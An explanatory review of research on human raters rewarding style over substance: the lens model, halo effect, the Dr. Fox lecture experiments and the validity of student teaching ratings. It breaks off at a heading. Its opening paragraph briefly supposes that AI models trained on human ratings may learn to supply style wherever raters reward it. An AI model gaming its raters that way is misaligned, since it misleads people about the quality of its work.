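# How human evaluators come to reward style over substance

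## What it means to rate style above substance

People who judge lecturers, witnesses, job candidates, essays, doctors or wine tend to respond to style as well as substance. Research on this tendency goes back about a century and spans several fields. Education researchers study the questionnaires students use to rate their teachers, psychologists of law study witnesses, and economists study wine. Such judgments help decide who gets promoted, believed, hired or paid, so it matters how closely they reflect quality. This also matters for AI, because developers use human ratings to train many models to produce outputs that people rate highly, and these models may learn to supply style wherever raters reward it.

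Suppose a plumber mends a leaking pipe and the customer scores the quality of the work from one to five. The soundness of the repair is the *substance*, the quality the customer has to judge. The plumber's tidy van and assured explanation are *style*, features of presentation that could change without affecting the repair. A *cue* is any observable feature from which the customer infers quality, including the van, the explanation and a damp patch under the sink. A *criterion* is an independent measure of the substance, such as whether the pipe leaks again within two years. *Validity* is how closely the scores track that criterion.

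Style, as defined here, can still be evidence of substance. Plumbers who keep a tidy van may also solder carefully, and if they do, a customer who knows nothing about soldering is right to consider the van. Whether a rater who responds to style is making a mistake depends on how well style predicts substance, which researchers have to measure.

### Three ways to test a rater

One approach is to vary the style and hold the substance fixed. The same plumber makes the same repair in a hundred houses, and a coin toss decides whether he explains himself with assurance or works in silence. If the talkative visits score clearly higher, manner caused the difference. But the researcher chose how far apart the two performances were, so the size of the effect says little about how much manner matters among real plumbers. The experiment has also cut whatever link normally joins manner to workmanship,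 and so it cannot show that customers go wrong by heeding manner in ordinary life. And the substance has to stay put, which is harder to arrange with a lecture than with a pipe, since a livelier delivery of the same script may teach more. (The 1973 lecture experiment that made this subject famous had no second version of the lecture to compare.)

Alternatively, the researcher can observe without intervening, and correlate customers' scores for several hundred plumbers with the record of later leaks. This measures validity directly, under real conditions, but it does not explain a poor result. Customers may have been swayed by style, scored at random, or noticed something worthwhile that the leak record does not capture. A good result is also ambiguous, because if confident plumbers happen to be better, the scores of customers who judge only confidence will still correlate reasonably well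 with the leak record.

The remaining design hides the cue by having customers score photographs of the finished joint without ever meeting the plumber. If the scores change, something about the meeting was affecting them. A change alone doesn't show which set of scores is better, so the researcher again needs a criterion, such as whether the joint leaks. If the scores from photographs predict leaks better than the scores from visits, the plumber's manner was misleading customers, but if they predict leaks worse, hiding the meeting removed useful information.

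### What a correlation is worth

Researchers usually report validity as a correlation, written r. They express each plumber's rating as a distance from the average rating, in units of the typical spread, and do the same for the criterion. They then multiply the two numbers for each plumber and average the products. The result lies between −1 and 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. By the statistician Jacob Cohen's customary labels, 0.1 is small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large. But *Common language effect size for correlations* (Liu, Carlson and Kelley, 2019) points out that people can't see or feel an average of products.

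A more useful translation comes from Dunlap (1994), in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*. Pick two people at random. How often is the one with the higher rating truly the better of the two? If ratings and true quality are jointly normal (roughly, both follow bell curves and the relation between them is a straight line plus noise), the answer is

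1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

The formula above follows from a geometric argument. The difference between the two people's ratings and the difference between their true qualities are jointly normal, centred on zero, with the same correlation r. After a suitable rescaling, the pair of differences becomes a point that is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. One line through the origin separates positive from negative rating differences, another does the same for quality, and the two lines meet at an angle of arccos(r). The higher-rated person is the worse one only when the point lands in one of two opposite wedges between the lines, which together fill arccos(r)/π of the circle. The higher-rated person is therefore the better one with probability 1 − arccos(r)/π.

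At r = 0.2, the higher-rated of two people is truly better 56% of the time, and at r = 0.4, 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. *CL*, a teaching note on the statistic (Wuensch, 2015), includes a table showing that a correlation of 0.7 is needed to reach 75%. Wuensch illustrates the statistic with Karl Pearson's 1896 data on the heights of fathers and sons, where r was 0.40. If Joe is taller than Sam, there is a 63% chance that Joe's son is taller than Sam's. Liu and colleagues show that 63% is also the chance that a father of above-average height has a son of above-average height. So a student questionnaire with a validity of 0.4 would place a lecturer on the correct side of average a little under two times in three. That is a poor basis for judging one person, though an institution that makes thousands of such choices would still benefit from it.

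Unreliable measurement is one reason published validities can be inaccurate, regardless of how well people judge. If the criterion is noisy, such as a short exam on which the same student would score differently next week, even a perfect judge could not match it. Under the usual assumptions, the observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the criterion's reliability, the share of variation in its scores that is not noise. With a reliability of 0.64, a true correlation of 0.5 would be observed as 0.4. Noise in the ratings lowers the observed correlation in the same way, but it should be interpreted differently because it is a real defect of a single person's rating, and averaging over many raters reduces it.

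The other common distortion is range restriction. A university can compare interview impressions with later teaching only for the people it hired. Dunbar and Linn (1991), in *Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance*, illustrate the problem with 5,000 simulated cases in which a test and job performance correlate at 0.60. Among the half with the higher test scores, the correlation is 0.398. The test is the same, but these people differ less on it, so the same amount of noise weakens the correlation more. Selection can even make the worse of two predictors look clearly better. In another of their examples, an institution selects on a predictor with a validity of 0.50 instead of one with a validity of 0.45. When it admits only the top tenth, the validities among those admitted are 0.23 and 0.31, respectively.

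During the Second World War, aptitude tests kept large numbers of applicants out of US Army Air Forces pilot training, so nobody could observe how the rejected men would have flown. DuBois (1947), in *The Classification Program*, describes how the service tested this directly in 1943 by waiving its mental requirements and sending about 1,300 men to train with no aptitude cut-off. It left their aptitude scores off their service records so that the training schools could not know who had tested badly. Few employers can run such an experiment, so most rely on statistical corrections. These require assumptions about how the selection worked and can overcorrect: Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, concluded that the validities of hiring methods were considerably lower than researchers had thought.

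Selection also distorts the apparent relation between style and substance. Suppose a department hires on the sum of charm and scholarship. A candidate who is weak in one then gets in only by being strong in the other. Sackett, Lievens and colleagues showed in 2007 that choosing people on such a composite can greatly change the correlation between its parts. Charm and scholarship may appear opposed among those hired even if they were unrelated among the applicants, and a colleague who sees only those hired could wrongly conclude that charm is a sign of shallowness.

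### Cues and the lens model

The standard framework for thinking about cues is the lens model of the psychologist Egon Brunswik. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to his colleague Fritz Heider. A judge cannot observe the criterion directly and sees only cues, which stand between the two like a lens. Brunswik called the strength of a cue's relation to the criterion its ecological validity. The cue's weight in the judgment is its utilization. The judge does well when utilization matches validity. A judge rates style above substance by giving a large weight to a cue, such as assurance, that has little relation to the truth.

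Kenneth Hammond brought the model to clinical psychology in 1955. Ten clinicians each estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four factors in the patients' Rorschach inkblot responses, and Hammond compared the estimates with the patients' scores on a standard IQ test. The median clinician's estimates had a correlation of 0.47 with the test scores. By Dunlap's formula, a clinician with that correlation would pick the higher-scoring of two patients about 66% of the time.

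It would be wrong to put the whole shortfall down to bad judgment. An equation that researchers derived from the model in the 1960s splits accuracy into parts. In its simplest form, which leaves out anything beyond a weighted sum of the cues,

accuracy = G × R(e) × R(s).

R(e) is how well the cues could predict the criterion if someone weighted them ideally. R(s) is how consistently the judge applies his or her own policy. People are far from perfectly consistent; as Kaufmann and colleagues observe, they often give different judgments when the cues are identical. G is the match between the judge's weights and the ideal ones. If R(e) and R(s) are both 0.8, a judge with ideal weights (G = 1) would still reach a validity of only 0.64. Giving style too much weight lowers only G, so low validity is weak evidence that a judge overweights style until someone has estimated R(e) and R(s).

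### The halo effect

A good or bad impression of one trait can also spread to ratings of unrelated traits, an effect the psychologist Edward Thorndike named *halo* in 1920. Bingham and Freyd's textbook *Procedures in employment psychology* (1926) reports his figures. One judge rated 137 aviation cadets on an army scale, and his ratings for intelligence correlated at 0.58 with those for leadership, 0.51 with those for physique and 0.64 with those for character. Across eight judges, ratings of general ability as an officer had an average correlation of 0.67 with ratings of flying, a specialised skill.

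These numbers look too high, but nobody knows what they should be. Good qualities may really go together to some extent, and a correlation between two ratings reflects both that true overlap and the judge's error. For this reason, *Nature and consequences of halo error*, a later review, recommends a moratorium on the use of halo indices as outcome measures in applied research.

In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) showed 118 University of Michigan students a seven-minute interview with a Belgian psychology instructor who spoke English with a marked accent. Half saw a version in which he was warm, respectful of students and keen on discussion. The other half saw a version in which he was cold and distrustful, and set weekly quizzes because otherwise students would not do the reading. On an eight-point scale of liking, he averaged 5.48 in the warm version and 3.18 in the cold one.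 The students also rated his physical appearance, mannerisms and accent. Most who saw the warm version found his looks and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The warm group was about evenly split on his accent, while the cold group overwhelmingly disliked it.

He may have smiled more when playing the warm part. To check, Nisbett and Wilson showed the tapes without sound to 34 other students, whose ratings of his looks and mannerisms barely differed between versions. This is decent evidence that those two traits stayed the same, though a group this small could miss a modest difference, and silent tapes cannot show whether his accent changed.

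The students were unaware of this effect. When asked whether their liking for the man had affected their other ratings, most said it had not. Those who had seen the cold version believed the influence ran the other way, and that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. A rater's sincere assurance that style played no part is therefore very weak evidence that it didn't. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that rules on blind review should guard against bias from honest judges as well as corrupt ones.

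### Three faults that look alike

A customer may give five stars to a bad repair for several reasons. She may have believed the joint was sound because the plumber seemed sure of himself. She may have known it was botched but rewarded him for being kind or coming out on a Sunday. Or the form may have asked how satisfied she was with the visit, in which case she answered truthfully and the mistake is to read her answer as a measure of the plumbing. Bingham and Freyd drew a similar distinction about judges whose ratings of a person never change. Such a judge may have learned nothing new, may have changed his mind but be hiding his earlier mistake, or may be using a scale that can't express the change.

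The remedy depends on why ratings follow the plumber's manner. If customers misperceive the work, it helps to hide the plumber's manner or teach them what a good joint looks like. This does little about a customer who knows the truth and is being generous; she needs a reason to report it. If the form asks a bad question, the question needs rewriting. To tell these cases apart, a researcher can ask customers to predict the criterion itself, such as whether a pipe will leak within two years, and pay them for accuracy. If the predictions still follow the plumber's manner, customers are misperceiving the work. If the predictions are accurate but the star ratings don't reflect the quality of the work, the cause is either what customers choose to reward or what the form asks, and changing the wording will help show which.

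Even the case of the Belgian instructor is hard to classify as rating style above substance. Students rated how they would feel about his accent if they took his course, on a scale from extremely appealing to extremely irritating. No criterion exists for an irritating accent, so a student who disliked him and found his voice grating may have reported her feelings with complete accuracy, even though she was mistaken about what caused them.

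## The Dr. Fox lecture

In 1970 Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly hired an actor to give a deliberately meaningless lecture to an audience of professionals, who rated it highly. Critics of *student ratings*, the questionnaires on which students score a course or teacher, have cited the experiment since its publication in 1973. They usually take it as proof that a lively speaker can make people believe they have learned something when they haven't. Ware's later experiments make that interpretation hard to defend.

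### The 1973 study

*The Dr. Fox Effect* (Knight, 1977) restates the three researchers' hypothesis that a sufficiently impressive lecture could leave experienced students satisfied that they had learned, even if its content was irrelevant, contradictory and meaningless. The actor, Michael Fox, had played doctors on television and knew nothing about game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice. According to Improbable Research's *The Legendary Dr Fox Lecture*, he trained for the part only the day before. He turned a *Scientific American* article on game theory into a talk full of waffle, invented words and contradictions.

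At a conference at Lake Tahoe, the organisers billed him as Dr. Myron L. Fox, an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour. His talk was titled "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education". Armstrong (1980) reports that the schedule allowed an hour for the talk and half an hour for discussion. Fifty-five people in three groups took part. *Footage of the Michael Fox lecture*, an online discussion of the study, lists the groups as 11 people at a teacher-training conference, 11 mental health educators, and 33 educators and administrators on a graduate course in educational philosophy.

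Afterwards the listeners answered eight yes-or-no questions. Most said Fox seemed interested in his subject, did not dwell on the obvious, used enough examples, organised his material well and presented it interestingly. Over 90% said he had stimulated their thinking, according to ergo's *Editorial* on the experiment. At least one listener claimed to have read his publications. Armstrong adds that nobody realised the lecture was nonsense.

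Several of these answers were probably true, since Fox did seem interested and was entertaining. David Walker points out in his editorial that the researchers never asked people whether they had understood the lecture or what they had learned from it. Some of the written comments suggest that listeners were lost. One listener complained that Fox left out the last few phrases that would have tied his ideas together. A commenter in the online discussion takes this as a face-saving way to admit having understood nothing. The answers about organisation and examples are harder to defend, since the talk was a string of non sequiturs.

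The 1973 article nonetheless concluded that student satisfaction "may represent little more than the illusion of having learned". In a 1974 paper with Reed Williams, *An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"*, Ware conceded that the original study could not show this, because nobody had tested the listeners or asked them to rate their learning.

The study also had no control group, a weakness that both the researchers and their critics acknowledged, according to Marsh's *Students' Evaluations of University Teaching* (1984). Some popular accounts, such as Learning Spy's *What Dr Fox teaches us about the importance of subject knowledge* (2016), wrongly describe a second group who heard a real scientist. This error may come from confusion with the later experiments, which did compare lectures, though the same actor gave all of them.

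Few of the people who cite the study have seen the lecture. Mikhail Simkin wrote to 70 authors who had cited the 1973 article, and of the 48 who replied, five had watched the film (Kurtz, 2014, *Reevaluating ‘Dr. Fox Effect,’ Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lesson*).

### Six versions of one lecture

In the autumn of 1973 Ware and Williams ran a proper comparison at Southern Illinois University. They filmed Michael Fox giving six versions of a lecture on the biochemistry of memory. The lecture had three levels of content, with 26, 14 or 4 substantive points. Where they removed points, they filled the time with unrelated examples, short stories, descriptions of experiments without the results, and talk about what the lecture would cover. Fox delivered each level twice, once with enthusiasm, humour and warmth, and once flatly. Each tape had its own script, and the lively and flat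 versions with the same number of points probably differed in wording, because the lively ones included humour.

Ware and Williams randomly divided three existing classes among the tapes, so each student saw only one. Nobody introduced the speaker. The students then filled in an 18-item rating form and took a 26-question multiple-choice test. The analysis covered 207 students.

| Average score | 26 points | 14 points | 4 points |
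|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, lively delivery | 58.0 | 59.1 | 53.9 |
| Rating, flat delivery | 48.7 | 35.5 | 34.4 |
| Test, lively delivery | 12.5 | 10.9 | 9.5 |
| Test, flat delivery | 9.5 | 7.7 | 8.4 |

With flat delivery, cutting the lecture from 26 content points to 4 lowered the average rating by 14.3. With lively delivery, the same cut lowered it by only 4.1, which was not statistically significant. The data show that students reacted less to missing content when the delivery was lively, but Ware and Williams went a little too far in concluding that a lively lecturer's ratings were not sensitive to content. Individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 14, and each tape had about 35 students on average, so the true drop with lively delivery could have been anything from nothing to roughly ten.

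The test scores are less well known. Students of the lively lecturer did better at every level of content, and those who saw the lively lecture with 4 points had the same average score as those who saw the flat lecture with 26. Averaged across content levels, students answered 2.4 more questions correctly after a lively lecture than after a flat one. Averaged across delivery styles, they answered about 2.1 more correctly after a lecture with 26 points than after one with 4. These results suggest that students who gave the lively lecturer a higher rating were usually rating the lecture from which students learned more.

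The correlation between the six average ratings and the six average test scores in the table is 0.87. This is a poor estimate of the ratings' validity because it rests on group averages for six artificial lectures, and much of it comes from delivery, which pushed ratings and test scores in the same direction. But it fits poorly with the study's reputation as evidence that ratings are worthless. The ratings had a narrower failure, which was that they barely distinguished a full lecture from a nearly empty one when the same charming man gave both.

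### Why liveliness did both

The simplest explanation for the higher test scores is that listeners paid more attention. An earlier experiment by Coats and Smidchens supports this. Lecturers delivered a script word for word with either more or less gesture, vocal inflection and animation, and listeners learned more from the dynamic version. The experiment did not include ratings.

Attention may not be the whole explanation, however. The thinnest lecture covered the answers to only four of the test's 26 questions. Suppose each question had four options. A student who learned all four points and guessed at the remaining 22 would then score, on average,

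4 + 22/4 = 9.5,

which is what the group with lively delivery scored. A whole class is unlikely to have absorbed everything from a single viewing, so some students probably knew a few answers already or reasoned their way to them. Prior knowledge should have been similar across the randomly formed groups, but effort need not have been. Ware and Williams themselves raised the possibility that a lively lecturer makes students try harder on the test, and said they were running another study to find out.

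It is less obvious why lively delivery hid the missing content. If students had simply added a bonus for charm, the lively lecturer's ratings would have fallen as much as the flat one's when he left things out. The difference may come from the stories used as filler. A short story is pleasant when told with warmth and good timing but tedious in a monotone, so replacing content with stories would hurt a dull speaker's ratings far more. On this view, the students who saw the flat tapes were just more bored by the filler, not better at noticing how much the lecture covered. Their ratings fit this fairly well, since they rated the flat lectures with 14 points (35.5) and 4 points (34.4) almost the same.

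Marsh offers the related explanation that people can judge liveliness on its own because they have heard many speakers, but to judge coverage they need to know what a lecture on the subject should contain. These students had no textbook or other lecture to compare this one with. Four points in twenty minutes might seem reasonable even to an instructor. Marsh cites an experiment in which Leventhal and colleagues showed students two lectures by the same person. The students rated the second lecture higher if the first had been poor and lower if it had been good, so their standard depended on what they had just seen.

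### Students with a reason to learn

The students in the 1973 experiment had little at stake, whereas students in a real course would expect an exam. Williams and Ware tried to address this difference in a 1976 experiment by telling some students about the test before the lecture and others only afterwards. They again used three levels of content and two styles of delivery. Knight quotes their conclusion that, as before, ratings of the highly expressive lectures did not reflect how much the lecturer covered or how much students achieved.

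That conclusion concerned total ratings, which combine answers to quite different questions. Marsh and Ware (1981), in *Effects of expressiveness, content coverage, and incentive on multidimensional student rating scales*, reanalysed data from two of the experiments. They used factor analysis, which finds groups of questions whose answers tend to rise and fall together, and identified five components of the ratings, including the instructor's enthusiasm, his knowledge, and his organisation and clarity. They then examined each component under three levels of incentive.

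In the condition most like a classroom, students knew before the lecture that they would take a test and be rewarded according to the number of correct answers. In this condition, lively delivery raised only the ratings of enthusiasm. The amount of content affected test scores and ratings of knowledge and, by Marsh's later account, of organisation and clarity. These students' ratings therefore distinguished delivery from content, and it is hard to call their higher ratings of enthusiasm for the lively lecturer a bias.

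Without an incentive, the results were much closer to the original claim. Delivery affected test scores and all five components of the ratings more than content did. The effect on test scores suggests why the incentive mattered. Students who expect a reward for correct answers will listen even to a dull speaker, and they have reason to notice whether he is telling them anything. Without that reward, they depend on the speaker to keep them listening.

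Splitting the ratings into components does not explain the change by itself, because Marsh and Ware used the same components in every condition. Still, "only enthusiasm was affected" means that they detected no effect on the other components, and an effect too small to detect could remain. It is also uncertain which condition best represents a real lecture hall. A reward for remembering a short video may concentrate the mind more than an exam two months away. (Marsh also had a stake in the question, as the developer of a student rating form of his own.)

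In 1982, Abrami, Leventhal and Perry combined these experiments in a meta-analysis, which Marsh summarises. Liveliness had a substantial effect on overall ratings and a small effect on test scores, while content showed the reverse pattern. In lens model terms, students gave liveliness more weight than its relation to learning justified, and coverage too little. The tendency of liveliness to hide missing content, which made Ware and Williams's result so striking, was minor across the studies, and neither it nor any other interaction explained more than 5% of the variation in ratings.

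Whether an effect is "substantial" or "small" depends on how different the researchers made the versions of the lecture, and no one had shown that real lecturers differ as much as a lively Michael Fox and a flat one, or that any of them leave out 22 points in 26. Tapes made at the University of Manitoba produced effects twice as large as those from Ware and Williams's tapes, on both ratings and test scores. Marsh adds that a link between content and test scores was almost certain, since students took the test straight after the lecture and the thin version covered only four of the test's questions. The padding may also have had an effect of its own by making the thin lectures confusing. These experiments show that delivery can affect ratings and, to some extent, learning.

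### Showing the film again

In 1973, Naftulin and his colleagues left open whether the listeners thought they had learned. Four decades later, Eyal Peer and Elisha Babad put that question to university students in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited* (2014). Babad had cited the original article without having seen the film. Kurtz reports that watching it changed Babad's opinion of the research and prompted the new study. Their study is the only replication listed in FORRT's *The Doctor Fox Lecture*, an entry in a database of replications.

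Peer and Babad showed students the original footage and gave them the original questionnaire, and the students liked Dr. Fox too. The researchers then tried to make the high ratings go away:

- Survey respondents tend to agree with whatever statement is in front of them, so Peer and Babad reversed the wording of the questions and, in some versions, warned students about the tendency.
- A grand introduction might have intimidated the audience, so they cut the part that presented Fox as a world expert.
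- Listeners who knew no game theory could hardly spot the nonsense, so they showed the film to graduate students who had studied it.
- A choice between yes and no might have been too crude, so they also used six-point scales.

The ratings stayed favourable throughout. But when Peer and Babad asked students directly whether they had learned anything from the hour-long nonsense lecture, almost all said they had not, however the researchers worded the question.

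This is strong evidence against the original interpretation, at least for students, but weaker evidence that people can judge their own learning in general. A lecture with no content is the easiest case, and students who recognize that they learned nothing may still be unable to tell whether they learned a little or a lot. The direct question may also have made them reflect in a way they otherwise wouldn't have. Later experiments with fluent instructors are a harder test of this ability because the lectures have content.

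### Where the error lay

Raters may give a bad lecture high marks because they misjudged it, knowingly rewarded something else, or were asked about something other than learning. For the 1973 lecture, the evidence favours the last explanation. Most of the questions were about Fox's manner or his ability to interest people, and when Peer and Babad added one about learning, the raters answered it accurately. The people who read the ratings as a measure of learning were mainly the ones who made the mistake.

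That can't account for everything. It is reasonable to ask whether a lecture was well organised, and an audience that says yes about a string of non sequiturs is wrong. Marsh and Ware's results also suggest that students without an incentive misjudged the instructor, because they rated him as more knowledgeable when he was lively, even though he covered the same amount of material. This resembles the halo effect that Nisbett and Wilson found with their Belgian instructor, except that here the effect seems to have weakened when students had a reason to listen for content.

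These experiments do least to test the possibility that listeners were being generous. A listener may have realised that Fox was talking rubbish and still given him good marks for an enjoyable hour. As a follow-up, Marsh suggested asking students after the lecture which of the test questions the lecturer had covered. He expected that their ratings of coverage would then become more accurate. The same question would also separate the two remaining explanations, because a student who can list what was missing and still gives top marks for coverage has not been fooled.

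## Student ratings and measured learning

In the Dr. Fox experiments, researchers compared filmed lectures that they had made unusually lively or dull, and unusually full or empty of content. A university that uses student ratings in promotion decisions needs to know whether students learn more from its highly rated teachers than from the others. Researchers have been measuring this in real courses since at least 1949. Their best-known estimate, from 1981, was a correlation of 0.43 between ratings and learning, but recent estimates are close to zero.

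### One course, many teachers

A large introductory course often runs in parallel sections, each with its own teacher. If every section follows the same syllabus and takes the same final exam, researchers can correlate the sections' average teacher ratings with their average exam scores. This is called the *multisection design*. It uses the common exam to measure learning, so researchers don't have to compare learning across subjects. Students usually rate their teacher before the final exam, so their ratings don't just reflect their exam results, although they have often seen earlier marks.

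Ideally universities would assign students to sections at random, but few do. If able students choose popular teachers, those teachers' sections will do well on the exam regardless of how well they are taught. The better studies therefore adjust exam scores for students' earlier grades or test results. The design also yields only one data point per section, so a study of 500 students in five sections has a sample size of five.

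In 1981 Peter Cohen pooled 68 multisection studies and found a correlation of 0.43 between exam results and overall ratings of the teacher. By Dunlap's formula, the higher-rated of two teachers would have the better exam results 64% of the time. Cohen concluded that students "do a pretty good job of distinguishing among teachers" by how much they have learned. In 1989 Kenneth Feldman broke the ratings down by question and reported higher correlations for some, including 0.57 for preparation and organisation and 0.56 for clarity.

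### Correcting for small studies

Cohen gave every study equal weight, although more than a third of them had ten or fewer sections. Correlations from so few sections are very unstable. Two studies of introductory psychology from 1953, each with five sections, produced correlations of 0.89 and −0.80.

If this were only noise, it would largely cancel out in an average. But with five sections, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant, while with 100 sections 0.2 is enough. If journals prefer significant results, the small studies that get published will tend to be the ones where chance produced a very large correlation. Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, checked Cohen's data for this pattern. His article didn't give the size or result of each study, so they obtained his doctoral dissertation on microfilm and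 looked up the number of sections in the original reports. They found that the correlations were indeed smaller in larger studies.

They corrected for this in several ways. The simplest was to keep only the studies with at least 30 sections. Another, *limit meta-analysis*, estimates how the correlation changes with a study's precision and extrapolates to a study so large that chance plays no part. Both methods gave a correlation of 0.27 for Cohen's data. Uttl and colleagues then ran a new search and found 97 multisection studies in 51 articles. The table gives their results for overall ratings of the teacher, with the correction by limit meta-analysis.

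| Studies | Pooled correlation | After correction | 95% interval after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's studies | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.10 to 0.42 |
| All 97 studies | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.03 to 0.21 |
| The 34 that adjusted for students' prior ability | 0.16 | −0.06 | −0.17 to 0.07 |

(The first pooled figure is below Cohen's 0.43 mainly because Uttl and colleagues gave larger studies more weight.) The same correction lowered Feldman's correlations to 0.05 for preparation and organisation and 0.11 for clarity. These results count against the hope that separate questions would do better than an overall score, as they did in Marsh and Ware's reanalysis of the Dr. Fox experiments.

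Uttl and colleagues concluded that the correlation between ratings and learning is zero, which is a little stronger than their data allow. Before the correction, the 34 studies that adjusted for ability had an average correlation of 0.16, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.32, so the estimate of zero depends heavily on the extrapolation. It assumes that small studies give higher correlations because of selective publication, and it would mislead if small and large courses differed in some other relevant way. Also, 394 of the roughly 1,040 sections in those 34 studies come from three economics courses in a single 2007 paper. But the case against Cohen's figure is strong. Even in his own data, the larger studies suggest a correlation of about 0.27, and the studies with better controls suggest a lower one.

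### The defenders and their interests

For three decades Cohen's result was the main support for using student ratings in decisions about staff. Marsh wrote in 2007 that the multisection studies supported the validity of ratings perhaps more than any other area of the research. Benton and Cashin wrote in their 2012 literature summary that students tended to learn more in classes that gave higher ratings. Defenders had good reasons to rely on this evidence, since the design uses an objective criterion and critics of student ratings had largely accepted both the design and the results. Questionnaires are also cheap, so even a correlation of 0.27 could make them worth using.

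Many of the defenders also had a stake in the answer. Uttl, Cnudde and White (2019), in *Conflict of interest explains the size of student evaluation of teaching*, returned to the 97 studies and searched articles, CVs and other public records for the researchers' ties. Marsh had founded a company to distribute his rating form. Benton worked for a nonprofit that sells one to universities, and Cohen held a post in a university office for instructional services when his meta-analysis appeared. Few of the articles declared such ties. (Uttl and colleagues learned of one researcher's company from a tax case.)

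The average correlation rose with the strength of the tie:

- 0.57 in the 15 studies with an author who worked for or owned an organisation selling rating forms
- 0.33 in the 24 studies with an author in an administrative post, such as a department head or dean
- 0.25 in the 12 studies from units that evaluate teaching
- 0.15 in three studies whose authors had designed a widely used form but had none of the ties above
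- 0.06 in the 43 studies with no tie that the researchers could find.

It is harder to say how much of this gradient the interests caused. The studies with commercial ties were also older and smaller. None had more than 31 sections and most had fewer than ten, so the bias that inflates small studies would have raised their average anyway. Across all 97 studies, those from before 1981 averaged a correlation of 0.31 and later ones 0.06. Clayson, who reviewed the same literature, suggests that a real relationship may have existed in the past and since disappeared. Interest also did not always lead to favourable results. Wilbert McKeachie was a known proponent of student ratings, a department chair and co-designer of a rating form, yet in 1971 he and his colleagues published a correlation of −0.20 from 32 sections of a psychology course. The ties are a good reason to give the early studies less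 weight, but they don't show that anyone distorted the results.

### Ratings of men and women

*Student Evaluations of Teaching (Mostly) Do Not Measure Teaching Effectiveness*, by Boring, Ottoboni and Stark, uses data from a French university that assigns students to instructors almost at random. All first-year students take the same six courses. Each course has one professor, a man, who lectures to about 900 students at a time, and many instructors who teach sections of 10 to 24. Students enrol in bundles of three sections and cannot pick individual instructors.

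The data include about 23,000 ratings. According to the review *Why so Few, Still?*, ratings had some relation to exam results in history but none in macroeconomics, microeconomics, political science or sociology. Male instructors received higher ratings than female ones, but their students did no better on the exams. In history, male students rated male instructors much more effective but learned more from female instructors. In lens model terms, these students gave weight to a cue, the instructor's gender, that had no ecological validity or was valid in the opposite direction.

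The French instructors had considerable freedom in how they taught, so men and women may still have taught differently in ways the exam did not capture. A randomised experiment in the United States deals with that objection better, because students did not know the instructor's real gender. In their summary for LSE (2016), Boring and colleagues report that women received lower ratings in both data sets. The experiment isolates the effect of gender, and the French data also show that men's higher ratings did not correspond to more learning.

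### Results in later courses

A final exam may be too narrow a measure of learning, because a teacher can raise scores by drilling the likely questions. Students who have learned a subject well should also do better in the courses that build on it. To test this, researchers need students who did not choose their teachers and cannot avoid the later courses. Students at the United States Air Force Academy meet both conditions.

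Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used the records of 10,534 students who attended the academy between 2000 and 2007. The registrar assigns students to sections at random, apart from spreading women and recruited athletes evenly. All sections of introductory calculus had the same syllabus and exams, and teachers could not set their own assignments. The teachers divided the exam marking by question, with one person marking the same question for every student in the course, so a lenient teacher could do little to raise the marks of their own students. Every student, including those who planned to study the humanities, then had to take further mathematics and engineering courses, and the registrar again chose their teachers at random.

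Carrell and West estimated each calculus teacher's effect on students' results in calculus and on their results in the later courses. Both effects were small. A teacher who was one standard deviation better raised a student's score by about 5% of a standard deviation. They compared these estimates with each teacher's average ratings over their career. On all six questions they report, students of higher-rated teachers tended to do better in calculus and worse in later courses. For the question about how effectively the teacher helped students learn, the rank correlation was 0.36 with results in calculus and −0.31 with later results. One teacher ranked last for students' later results, sixth in student ratings, and seventh for results in calculus.

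The pattern was the same when students rated how much they had learned. Peer and Babad's students answered that question correctly about Dr. Fox, and the cadets' answers were also partly right, since they matched the calculus exam results. The cadets' answers were a poor guide only to what students could do afterwards, which students can hardly know when they fill in the form.

Carrell and West could only speculate about the cause. All calculus teachers saw the exam before their students took it, so some may have taught to it. Consistent with that, students of teachers with more than three years' experience did worse in calculus but better in later courses, perhaps because experienced teachers covered more than the exam required. Students who found calculus easy with a helpful teacher may also have formed poor study habits. Or students who did badly in calculus may have worked harder later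 to repair their grades, in which case their calculus teachers deserve no credit for the later results.

There is also a statistical reason for caution about the finding that high ratings accompany worse later learning. Individual teachers' estimated effects on calculus results and on later courses had a strong negative rank correlation, −0.68. But the variances and covariance in Carrell and West's underlying model imply a correlation of only about −0.15, and they could not distinguish the covariance from zero. If the method of estimating individual teachers' effects exaggerates the negative correlation, then anything that goes with good calculus results, including high ratings, will seem to go with poor later results. The finding that high ratings do not reliably accompany better later learning is therefore more secure.

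### How much noise a section average contains

The academy's figures also help explain why ratings had a positive relation with current learning there, when the corrected multisection studies put it near zero. In Carrell and West's model of calculus scores, lasting differences between teachers account for a variance of 0.0028, other differences between sections for 0.0255, and differences between individual students for 0.70. Averaging over a section of 20 students reduces the last figure to 0.035. The share of variation in section averages that comes from lasting differences between teachers is then

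0.0028 / (0.0028 + 0.0255 + 0.035) ≈ 0.04.

A section average is thus a very unreliable measure of the teacher. Even a perfect judge's ratings of these teachers would correlate with section averages at only about 0.21, the square root of that share. A judge with a true validity of 0.5 would appear to have a validity of 0.1. Adding more sections makes the estimate more precise but does not raise this limit. Carrell and West partly avoided this problem because they had several sections for most teachers.

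The ceiling of 0.21 is very rough, because the estimated variance between teachers has a wide margin of error and a fixed syllabus at a military academy may leave teachers unusually little room to differ. If ratings can also reflect whatever makes one of a teacher's sections do better than another, the ceiling rises to about 0.67. Even so, the calculation changes how the multisection results should be read. A correlation near zero shows that ratings are a poor guide to a section's exam results, but it is weaker evidence that students cannot recognise a good teacher at all.

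### The same test in Milan

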